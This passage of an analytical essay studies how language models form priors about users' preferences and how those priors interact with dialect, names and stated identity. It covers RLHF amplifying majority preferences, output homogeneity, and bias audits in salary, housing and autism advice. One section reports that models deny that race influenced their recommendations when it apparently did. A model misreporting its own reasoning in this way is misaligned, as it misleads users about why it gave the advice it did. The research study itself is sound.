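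For the same reason, noisier hints harm a whole group even if its members want the same things on average as everyone else. With λ at 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for another, the average errors are 20 and 50. In Aigner and Cain's model of pay, the remaining uncertainty lowered a group's average pay only if the employer was risk-averse. In a chat, the errors harm the user directly, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. A model that interpreted one dialect less accurately than another would serve speakers of that dialect worse on average, even if it assumed nothing about what they wanted.

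### Compromise, majority or chance

A pace of 60 is possible, but many features have no middle option. A menu either contains meat or it doesn't, and a greeting card has to be in one language or another. The model must then pick an option, and how it picks affects which users lose out.

Suppose 70% of users want one option and 30% want the other. A model that always picks the likelier option satisfies all of the majority and none of the minority. If it instead sampled in proportion, giving a random 70% of users the first option and the rest the second, 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority would get what they want. That is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of all users, compared with 70% for always picking the likelier option. Sampling would satisfy some of the minority, but more users would lose out than benefit.

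The comparison changes if users can try again. With three independent samples, 97% of the majority and 66% of the minority see the option they want at least once, which is 88% of all users. If the model repeats the likelier option three times, the figure stays at 70%. But rejecting the first menu is also evidence of what the user wants, so a sensible model would not offer that menu again.

Training seems to push models towards always picking the likelier option. To tune a model on people's ratings, developers commonly train a second model to score answers as the raters would, and then adjust the first to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this leads when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers an option, the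 tuned model produces it with a probability proportional to:

(starting probability) × p^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two options, the model starts with no preference between them, and β is 0.1. The odds rise from 4:1 among raters to 4¹⁰:1 in the tuned model, which picks the majority's option 99.9999% of the time.

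The model's starting point can still matter when opinion is close. If 55% of raters prefer one option but the model initially favoured the other 10 to 1, then by the same formula the model gives the less popular option 57% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme form, preference collapse, in which a model that starts almost entirely on one side stays there and the other opinion is lost.

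Slocum and colleagues changed the training objective so that a developer can control the variety of outputs separately, and proved that one setting makes the model sample in proportion to raters' preferences. In their experiments, a setting between that one and the usual one gave the best results. They suggest that some disagreement between raters is error, which following the majority corrects. But if raters disagree because their tastes differ, following the majority suppresses the minority's preferences, and the ratings alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from error or taste.

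The scoring step itself tends to favour compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data, the scores rank answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen rival. This is an old voting rule called the Borda count. Imagine that 51 of 100 raters rank a sightseeing trip first, a mixed trip second and a walking trip last, while the other 49 rank the mixed trip first, the walking trip second and sightseeing last. Sightseeing beats a random rival 51% of the time. The mixed trip is preferred to sightseeing by 49 raters and to walking by all 100, an average of 74.5%, so it gets the top score even though most raters prefer sightseeing.

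Many developers first merge the raters' judgements into majority labels. If they do that here, sightseeing wins both of its contests 51 to 49 and comes first. So with the same 100 people, the default can be either the majority's favourite or a trip that everyone can tolerate, depending on whether the judgements are merged first.

A default also has to cover many features at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets an answer that is wrong on all three. But being in the minority on something is not rare. If a request leaves ten features open, 90% of users want the usual thing on each, and the tastes are unrelated, only about 35% of users want the usual thing on all ten. People with several unusual tastes at once suffer most.

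### How accurate a hint has to be

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a system that chooses between two options for each user, based on a noisy signal of what that user wants. A minority share π of users wants one option, and the rest want the other. The system knows π, updates correctly on the signal and gives each user the option they are more likely to want.

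Take a symmetric signal, one that is right with the same probability a for both kinds of user. Among users whose signal points to the minority option, a fraction π × a of the population really wants it, and a fraction (1 − π) × (1 − a) does not. The system should switch only if the first number is larger:

π × a > (1 − π) × (1 − a), which simplifies to a > 1 − π

Without a signal, the majority default is right for a fraction 1 − π of users, where π is the minority share, so a signal is worth following only if its accuracy exceeds 1 − π. Suppose 20 of 200 users are in the minority and the signal is 85% accurate. It points to the minority option for 17 of those 20 users and for 27 of the other 180. Only 17 of these 44 users, or 39%, want the minority option, so all 200 users still get the default. The signal's accuracy would have to exceed 90% to change any guesses with a 10% minority, and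 99% with a 1% minority.

Two independent hints that a user wants the minority option, each 85% accurate, together raise the chance that they do from 10% to 78%. The threshold also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a wrong answer harmed a minority user twice as much as a majority user, the 17 correct switches would outweigh the 27 mistaken ones.

Haupt also asks how often the system gives users the minority option. If the noise follows the same bell curve for both types of user, the system gives the minority option to fewer people than want it, and to fewer still as the noise grows. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation half the distance between the two types, a 10% minority gets its option 46% of the time and the majority gets its own 98% of the time, so only 6% of all users receive the minority option. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the minority's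 rate to 4% and raises the majority's above 99%.

Haupt states a more general theorem, that under any symmetric noise the share of users who get the minority option is no larger than the share who prefer it. The theorem is wrong as stated, because one inequality in the proof runs in the wrong direction. With a yes-or-no signal that is 95% accurate for everyone, 19 of the 20 minority users and 9 of the other 180 get the minority option, which is 14% of users instead of 10%. The direct question in the China example also gave the minority option to too many users, producing 23 walking trips for 20 walkers.

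Premise 3 needs only a weaker claim, which holds for every symmetric signal, that the minority's error rate is never lower than the majority's. If the system follows both a signal that points to the minority option and the mirror-image signal that points to the majority option, it makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups. If it overrides the first signal and chooses the default, the mistakes affect only minority users.

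The majority loses this protection when the noise is uneven. Haupt shows that the share of users who get the minority option can then range from zero to twice the minority's share of the population. Suppose 10 of 100 users are in the minority, and all 10 send a certain signal, as do 9 of the 90 majority users. Someone who sends it has a 53% chance of wanting the minority option, so all 19 get it. Every minority user is satisfied and all nine mistakes fall on the majority, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

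This could happen in a chat if people with unusual needs had learned to mention them. Someone who never eats meat may well say so in the request, while someone who eats everything has no reason to mention it. But this helps only the people who speak up. Suppose that 6 of 20 minority users mention their preference, and 3 of the 180 others use similar words. Two thirds of the people who give this hint want the minority option, so it is strong enough to act on. Among those who don't give it, the estimated chance of wanting the minority option falls from 10% to about 7%, so the model becomes more confident in the default for all of them, including the other 14 minority users.

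## Whether the model's picture of the population is accurate

Haupt's model assumes that the system has an exact count of the users in the minority, and Aigner and Cain's assumes that the employer knows the true average skill of every group. Premise 2 assumes that a language model has equally accurate information about what people want.

### Employers who misjudge a group

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) is about discrimination that comes from mistaken beliefs about a group. Some of these beliefs are stereotypes, which exaggerate whatever sets a group apart. For example, someone may conclude that most Floridians are old because Florida has a larger share of old people than the rest of the country. Other mistakes come from missing information. An employer may be right about the average skill in a group but not know that mainly its more skilled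 members apply.

It is hard to tell from an employer's behaviour whether its beliefs are correct. In the earlier comparison of Phelps with Becker, two applicants with the same score got offers of 105 and 100, either because their groups' averages differed or because the employer disliked one group. The employer could also make the same offers if both groups had an average of 100 but it believed that one had an average of 90.

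A researcher who measures the groups' actual skills and finds them equal can rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but can't tell whether the unequal treatment comes from mistaken beliefs or dislike. Economists have often assumed that beliefs are correct and attributed all of the unequal treatment to dislike. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination in ten journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that 61.9% distinguished dislike from statistical discrimination, but only 6.7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

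In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as employers named the most they would pay each of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions. The workers' profiles gave their country, gender and age, but not how well they had done. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. The employers also predicted that the Americans would do much worse, so the lower offers may partly reflect a mistaken belief rather than prejudice. When they learned the true averages, they changed their offers in the direction that corrected the mistake. They also underestimated how much worse women had done than men, a mistake that favoured women.

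Giving employers more information about each worker can show whether a gap between groups comes from beliefs or from dislike. It can't show whether the beliefs are accurate, because a gap that comes from beliefs shrinks either way. For the same reason, an improvement in a language model's output after the user answers a question doesn't show that the model's prior about users was accurate.

A model's output may not reveal its prior either. If the model always picks the completion it rates most likely, it gives the same answer whether it estimates that 55% or 99% of users want that completion. Checking the prior requires asking the model for its estimate, as Bohren and colleagues asked the employers in their study, and comparing that estimate with the true figure for some population.

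### Which population

A model's default might reflect the people who wrote its training text, the people who rated its answers, the people who use it, or its developer's policy.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to name US states. When asked directly, models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures that closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. So the model had a fairly accurate picture of the text, though you couldn't see this from its ordinary answers. But the text is an imperfect guide to what users want. For example, people write about Beijing because it is a capital city as well as because they would like to holiday there.

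There have often been few raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list the sources of several public collections of ratings. In one from Anthropic, 115 people made 169,352 comparisons, all in English, and 28 of those people made most of them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' own collection has ratings from 3,603 people in five countries.

Raters can also choose only among the answers a model has written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues simulated a rater who always picks the most traditional answer, and tuned two of Meta's open Llama models on the choices. When the candidate answers were repeated samples from one model, the tuned models gave more traditional answers than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Taking candidates from 21 different models raised the rates for the two tuned models to just 53% and 56%. When a prompt asked for candidates with diverse values, the rates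 were 81% and 82%. Recruiting a representative set of raters may therefore achieve little if the answers they compare are all alike.

A developer could study its users instead, but they are a self-selected group. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) analyses a mathematical model in which people decide how much to tell an AI about their preferences. Those with the most unusual preferences are better off doing the task themselves. If this happens in practice, unusual preferences are rarer in the developer's records than in the population, and the developer makes the same kind of mistake as the employer who doesn't know which members of a group apply.

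Developers can also choose a default for reasons of their own. Castro and colleagues mention that xAI's chatbot Grok was prompted to hold specific political beliefs. Such a default isn't an estimate of what anyone wants, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is accurate. Other defaults probably reflect nobody's preferences or policy. According to the blog post *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

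### From a 60/40 split to one answer

Even if the raters represent the users perfectly, tuning can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a packed itinerary, 40 prefer free afternoons, and the model initially writes each kind half the time.

In the standard method, the scoring model gives two answers scores that differ by the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. With a 60/40 split, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and anyone who knows the gap can calculate the split from it.

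The split disappears if the developer tunes the language model only to maximize these scores. Every itinerary with free afternoons scores 0.41 lower than a packed one, so the model gets the highest average score by never writing one with free afternoons. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* points out that the same would happen with a 51/49 split. Only a penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β in Slocum and colleagues' formula, prevents this. With the penalty, the formula multiplies the starting model's odds of writing a packed itinerary rather than one with free afternoons by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

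| Penalty (β) | Odds of a packed itinerary after tuning | Share of packed itineraries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

Most developers set β at 0.1 or less, which puts them in the bottom half of the table. Halpern and colleagues warn that this tuning step can magnify errors that looked minor in the scores. If the developer had happened to recruit a group in which 45% of raters preferred packed itineraries, rather than 60%, the model tuned with β at 0.1 would write them 12% of the time instead of 98%.

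Raters also tend to prefer typical text, meaning text to which an untuned model gives a higher probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters considered the more typical answer more helpful. If two completions are otherwise equally good, this preference raises their starting odds to the power 1 + t/β, where t is the strength of the preference. They estimated t at 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another.

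If t is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a 60/40 split in the training text becomes 94/6. This is only an illustration, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured typicality per token (a word or part of one), not for whole answers. But it suggests that a default can become lopsided even if raters have no preference between the options themselves.

The formulas describe the result of tuning that runs to completion. Developers may stop earlier, which weakens the effect. But tuned models do give very lopsided outputs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to spread their answers evenly gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some tasks, the odds in favour of that option were over a million to one. Users can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, but doubling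 it would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

These models could describe the distribution they failed to produce, so a lopsided output is weak evidence that a model's prior is wrong.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended queries from real users and had each model answer each query 50 times. They measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

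For comparison, answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that any two sensible answers to the same query would score higher than that, since they share a topic, a length and a tone. Its reanalysis took answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and the other describing it as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the similarity, but not all of it.

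Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so they might make it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers too, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Comparing models with people would show whether models are more uniform, but it wouldn't settle premise 2, because what people write is not always what they want to receive. Someone whose first idea is a river may turn to a model for a different idea, and models can often provide one. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for something less obvious, the most common idea's share of the answers whose main idea they could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

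### Defaults compared with people's choices

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this more directly by surveying people about which replies they preferred. One of the four replies to each prompt was the default reply of Llama 3.3. If people had chosen at random, they would have picked the default 25% of the time. They picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

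The default suited most people in the United States, and it beat the average of the alternatives everywhere. But in India, people preferred one of the other replies 65% of the time. Participants also judged replies to prompts they hadn't written, and they might have chosen differently for their own.

These results change how the 41% figure from the same survey should be read. To work out which values people preferred, Zhang, Milli and colleagues excluded every choice of the default, because the default was usually a second secular or self-expressive option and would have skewed the results. In the United States, this removed most of the choices. When they included the default, people's scores moved towards self-expression but, unlike the models' English answers, remained balanced between traditional and secular values. So on the traditional-secular dimension, the default fits some users well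 but differs from what many others prefer.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from the models that guide tuning. The two agreed less on answers that divided the raters. Some of this is expected because the average ratings of divisive answers tend to fall in the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict. Even so, the scores are a poorer guide where tastes differ most.

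Models can also overestimate how common a minority taste is. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared the musical tastes of people simulated by language models with those in a real survey. OpenAI's model overstated the share of people who like a genre for 10 of 17 genres, Anthropic's for 13 and DeepSeek's for 14. For folk music, OpenAI's model was 64 percentage points too high, so the true share was at most 36% and the model's figure was at least 64%. A playlist based on that estimate would include folk by default as a majority taste, although most people don't like it. Simulating a survey respondent is a different task from making a playlist, so a model might not make the same mistake when choosing songs.

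### What a wrong prior does

Suppose 60 of 100 users want free afternoons in their itinerary, but the model underestimates their share. The table shows how many users get the wrong plan in three cases: the model has no evidence about them, each request contains a hint that is 85% accurate, or each user answers a question with 95% accuracy. The model updates correctly, using the true accuracy of the evidence.

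| Share the model thinks want free afternoons | Wrong plans with no evidence | Wrong plans with a hint | Wrong plans with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| 20% | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| 2% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the bottom three rows of the second column, the people with the wrong plans are the majority. So premise 3, that errors fall on people with unusual preferences, depends on premise 2. If the model's prior is wrong, the errors fall on people whose preferences it assigns a low probability.

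The three wrong priors produce the same plans until evidence arrives, and then their effects differ greatly. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so the evidence must make up for any error in the odds before it can change the plan. An estimate of 20% is far too low, but one good hint can correct it. At 2%, the model treats even a plain answer as a probable mistake and keeps the packed itinerary. A real model would probably trust a direct answer more than that, but it may well dismiss a hint.

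For preferences on a scale, the model can be wrong about the average or about how much people differ. In the example from the previous section, the average user wants a pace of 50, preferences have a variance of 100, and the noise in the hints has a variance of 25. The table gives the expected squared errors.

| What the model assumes | User at 30 | User at 50 | User at 70 | Average over all users |
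|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average and variance | 32 | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| Average of 70 | 80 | 32 | 16 | 36 |
| Variance of 25 | 106 | 6 | 106 | 31 |

If the model thinks the average pace users want is 70, a user who wants 70, which is unusually fast, gets better service than a user with average tastes. More reliable hints would reduce the errors, but the model's guesses would still be biased somewhat towards 70 unless the hints were perfect. Castro and colleagues find a similar result in their model, where an AI's bias in one direction affects what users produce even when they try to correct it.

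A model that has the right average but underestimates how much people differ treats real differences as noise. It gives the hints a weight of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.8, which slightly helps the user at 50 but more than triples the error for the users at 30 and 70. Castro and colleagues also find that when an AI's prior leaves out unusual preferences, almost all the harm falls on the people who hold them. In their model, people with common preferences barely benefit from the omission, because they accept the default either way.

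Castro and colleagues add that if everyone uses the AI, a prior that slightly exaggerates how common unusual preferences are can leave users as a whole better off than an accurate one.

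## Guesses from names, dialect and stated identity

So far the prior has been the same for all users. A language model is more like Phelps's employer when a cue about the user's group changes what it supplies.

Experiments on names, dialect and stated identity often don't separate three behaviors. A model may infer which group the user belongs to. It may use the group to guess preferences the user hasn't stated, as when it plans a menu. Or it may let the group affect an answer that doesn't depend on preferences, such as whether a landlord has broken the law.

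The employer in Phelps's model knows an applicant's group, but an AI model usually has to infer a user's group, and an uncertain inference should seldom change the result. In the menu example, 60% of group B and 10% of group A want a meatless menu. A model that assigns probability q to the user being in B should therefore estimate the chance that the user wants a meatless menu as 0.1 + 0.5q, which is above 50% only if q is above 0.8. Since a fifth of users belong to B, a name would have to be more than 16 times as common in B as in A to justify a different menu.

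### Inferring the group

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models guess a user's group from a question that contains no cue to it. They gave 18 models 212 neutral questions on subjects such as health and finance, and asked for the gender, race, income, location and education of each question's writer. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a group almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models tended to guess that the writer was male, white, high-income, urban and highly educated. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?", one reply described the writer as a white woman with a high income, partly because cruise passengers tend to be white and well off.

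The prompt invited these guesses by offering two options for each trait, telling the model to decide between them, and not listing "unknown". When Panda and colleagues added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, most of the guesses disappeared. The experiment therefore shows which traits models assign to users when forced to choose, which is closer to a prior about users than to a group-based guess.

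Panda and colleagues also checked whether the guesses were related to the answers. Three models answered each question once with no information about the user, once for a man and once for a woman. The neutral answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed, with a small to moderate difference of 0.04 to 0.49 standard deviations. The guess may not have shaped the answer, since a question about nursing could lead a model both to guess "female" and to write in a caring tone.

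Real conversations contain more clues, but models seem to gain little from them. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked a powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits of the people behind 7,481 conversations. The model scored higher than a rule of always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4 out of 100, while the rule scored 73.2.

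### Answers that should not depend on the user

Kearney and colleagues tested whether a user's identity affects a model's answers when it should make no difference. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, a public collection that records each person's background. To each conversation they added a final question about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts, or what salary to ask for. A doctor had checked that the advice on each symptom should be the same for everyone, and the salary questions gave the job, location, education and experience. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered each question with yes, no or a salary.

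For some subjects, the models gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Some differences ran in a consistent direction. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, and were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. But the largest average salary gap was just over $400.

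The share of questions affected makes the problem look bigger than it is, because with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions about which each model was least certain, and the answers to these are the easiest to change.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment with three other models and a second collection of conversations, and measured the size of the differences. Where salary gaps were significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most. On the other subjects, the groups furthest apart differed on at most 2.5 answers in 50. Individual conversations had far larger effects, with recommended salaries up to $20,000 apart.

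Most of that variation came from the topics people had been discussing. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that one model, Gemma 3 12B, recommended to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 or $184 to the difference, while changing the group adds $3 or $14. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary figures, and conversations about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower figures. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite, with lower salaries for older users.

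This kind of gap can arise without the model inferring the user's age, because the model treats all job-seekers alike and more of them are young. It therefore isn't statistical discrimination in Phelps's sense. But topic explains only part of the group differences. When Neplenbroek and colleagues accounted for it, the influence of group membership fell by about 14%.

These results bear on premise 4, that evidence about a person reduces the influence of their group. The salary questions already included everything that should determine pay, so a clarifying question could not have added anything relevant, yet small gaps remained.

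### Filling a gap in preferences

A student who asks which universities to consider leaves many preferences unstated. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a student who mentions being Black and gets a list that includes historically Black universities, which were founded to educate Black Americans. A student who mentions only volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities gets similar suggestions, without having asked for race to be considered.

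To measure the effect, the researchers sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned things that people associate with a race, and some used features of a dialect. The researchers then looked up the share of people at each recommended place who were of the user's race. Stating a race raised that share sharply for everyone except white users. Mentioning things associated with a race raised it less, and dialect had little or no effect.

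The models' default recommendations were roughly the same as those they gave to users who said they were white, so users of other races had to disclose their race to get a different list. Disclosure could also narrow their options. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to people who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study.

After each recommendation, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had stated a race other than white, the models nearly always answered yes. When users had only hinted at their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. For Black users asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about neighbourhoods, the recommended neighbourhoods averaged 36.5% Black residents where the model answered yes and 17.1% where it answered no, compared with 12.5% for requests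 with no cue. So race had some influence in the cases where the model answered no, but these averages don't show that every such answer was false. The same pattern could appear if race had changed only one list in five.

None of this shows whether the recommendations would suit real users, because the requests didn't come from real users. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with real people's preferences. It gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, and had them predict each person's answers to 55 questions. The profiles improved the predictions of five models. With GPT-5.1, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

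The profile also pulled predictions towards the typical answers of the person's group. In 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's prediction was closer to those typical answers than the person's own answer was. An answer from another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time. Zhong and colleagues treat the excess over 50% as stereotyping.

Phelps's model suggests a milder interpretation. An employer who knows only an applicant's group should predict the group mean, which is closer to the centre than almost any member is. If answers within a group have a variance of 100, guessing the mean gives an expected squared error of 100, while copying a random member's answer gives 200. An AI model that matched the 50% figure by copying random members would look less stereotyped, but its errors would be larger on average.

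But some of the results don't fit the model of an employer with accurate beliefs about groups. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the profile made the predictions worse and still moved 69.4% of them towards the centre.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, but its correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.54 or 0.57, which was lower than when it had no information at all. So a prediction can move away from the group's average without getting closer to the individual. GPT-5 had written the conversations from the same profiles, so they contained nothing the real person had said.

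### Different cues to the same group

Researchers usually choose one cue, such as a list of names, and treat the result as the effect of race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue changes the result. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2. They used a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label to signal that the user was Black or white. They also rewrote requests in African American Vernacular English and compared them with the standard English originals.

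For each request, the researchers measured how much adding a cue to the user's race changed the model's answer. These changes had an average correlation of about 0.66 for different cues to the same race, compared with about 0.98 for the same kind of cue to different races. Whether the model was given a name or a dialect therefore mattered more than whether the name was typically Black or typically white.

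In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, one cue put Black users ahead of white users and another put them behind, both by statistically significant margins. The same was true of men and women. An audit that used only one cue would have shown the gap in a different direction from most of the other cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

Models recognize some cues far better than others. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time from names, 9.7% from dialect, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Its salary advice varied with the race it inferred, and it recommended about $1,200 more when it took a user to be Black than when it took the user to be white.

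Cues also change the prompt in other ways. Rewriting a request in dialect changes its grammar, and adding an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and introduces a topic. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Phelps's employer can't use a group average without knowing the group, but a model apparently can treat groups differently without inferring anything about them. However, asking a model to name a user's race is an imperfect test of what it has inferred, so the model may have inferred the user's race without saying so.

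Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models and six cues. They compared groups by age, gender and race on eight sets of questions, for a total of 24 comparisons. Twenty showed a significant difference when the user stated an identity in the message, but only one did when the developer's instructions to the model gave the user's name. When the cue was real earlier conversations, nine did, and another cue produced the same pattern in only two of those nine.

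An audit measures the effect of the cue it tests, but the effect on a group also depends on how often its members send that cue. Suppose a model recommends salaries $2,000 lower to people who state that they belong to a group and $500 higher to people who write in the group's dialect. If 2% of the group state their identity and a different 30% use the dialect, the average salary recommended to the group rises by $110 (−$40 + $150). An audit based on stated identity would correctly find the $2,000 penalty, but anyone who took it as the effect on the whole group would wrongly conclude that the model lowers the group's average.

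The choice of cue limits what the earlier studies can show. The real conversations that Kearney and colleagues used are closer to everyday use than a stated label, but they mix identity with topic. A label isolates identity, but users may rarely state theirs. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that users actually send and reporting each one separately. An audit that finds no gap with names is weak evidence that a model treats a group fairly, because the model may infer little from names.

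### Personalisation or stereotype

A user's identity sometimes changes the correct answer. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness with nausea is a heart-attack symptom for many women but may not be an emergency for most men. When identity doesn't affect the correct answer, as in the salary questions, giving different groups different answers is a mistake. Preferences are harder to judge, because a user who states an identity may want the model to use it.

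Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied the social advice that AI models give autistic people. They generated 345,000 replies from six models to everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. In one dilemma, coworkers invite a tired user out for drinks. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining such invitations 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74.4% when the user did. Across the six models, mentioning autism made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. It also made most of the models more likely to advise against going on a date or trying something new.

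A model has good reason to change its answer when a user states an identity. People don't usually mention facts they consider irrelevant, so a user who writes "I am autistic" before asking about a party probably expects it to affect the answer. Wohn and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some autistic users said they felt they had to disclose their autism to get advice that applied to them. A model that ignored the statement would give them the default advice for the majority, who may be well served by it without having to explain themselves. Kantharuban and colleagues make the same point about race, arguing that ignoring identity can deny some users the service that others get automatically.

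The case against is that a user who says "I am autistic" has said nothing about this party. Some autistic people would love to go, and the user is asking because they are undecided. Advice can also change what people do. Someone who is repeatedly told to stay at home gets less practice at going out, much as workers in Arrow's account stop acquiring skills when employers expect little of them. Kantharuban and colleagues raise a similar worry about neighbourhoods, since American cities have a long history of keeping minorities out of certain areas.

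Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilizing. One participant called it "neurotypical advice for autistics", and another thought a blunt reply was "not necessarily wrong". The interviews included too few people to show how common each reaction is.

Models don't seem able to tell reliably when a user's identity should affect a reply. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a reply that dwelt on identity although the user had disclosed only her gender. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that, among models that respond to speech, those with less gender stereotyping also tended to adapt less when users asked them to. Stating the speaker's group increased stereotyping as well as the adaptation users wanted.

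To separate the two, researchers would need to know what autistic users want in these situations. Suppose that 75% of those who disclose would rather decline such invitations, and that the model's advice doesn't otherwise track individual wishes. Claude's shift from 15.5% to 74.4% would then cut the share of users who get the wrong advice from 67% to 38%. If only 30% would rather decline, the same shift would raise that share from 36% to 60%. The shift reduces wrong advice overall only if more than half would rather decline, and nobody has measured that proportion, so the same replies could be useful personalisation or a harmful stereotype. Even if 75% would rather decline, users who wanted to go out would get worse advice for having disclosed.

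The survey would have to cover people who disclose autism to chatbots, since they may differ from autistic people in general. It should also ask them later which choice they were glad to have made, because someone who asks for advice may not yet know what they want.

A close match between a model's advice and a known stereotype would suggest where the advice came from, but not whether it is right for a particular user, since some users fit the stereotype and advice can be wrong for other reasons. Wohn and colleagues checked whether disclosing autism changed the advice in the same dilemmas as claiming a stereotypical trait, such as being introverted. For invitations, the two patterns matched fairly well with Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a correlation of 0.55, but averages across all the stereotypes ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. A more direct way to test whether the advice fits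 the user is to have the user add "I love parties" and see whether the advice follows that preference or the autism label.

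## What individual information does to discrimination in markets

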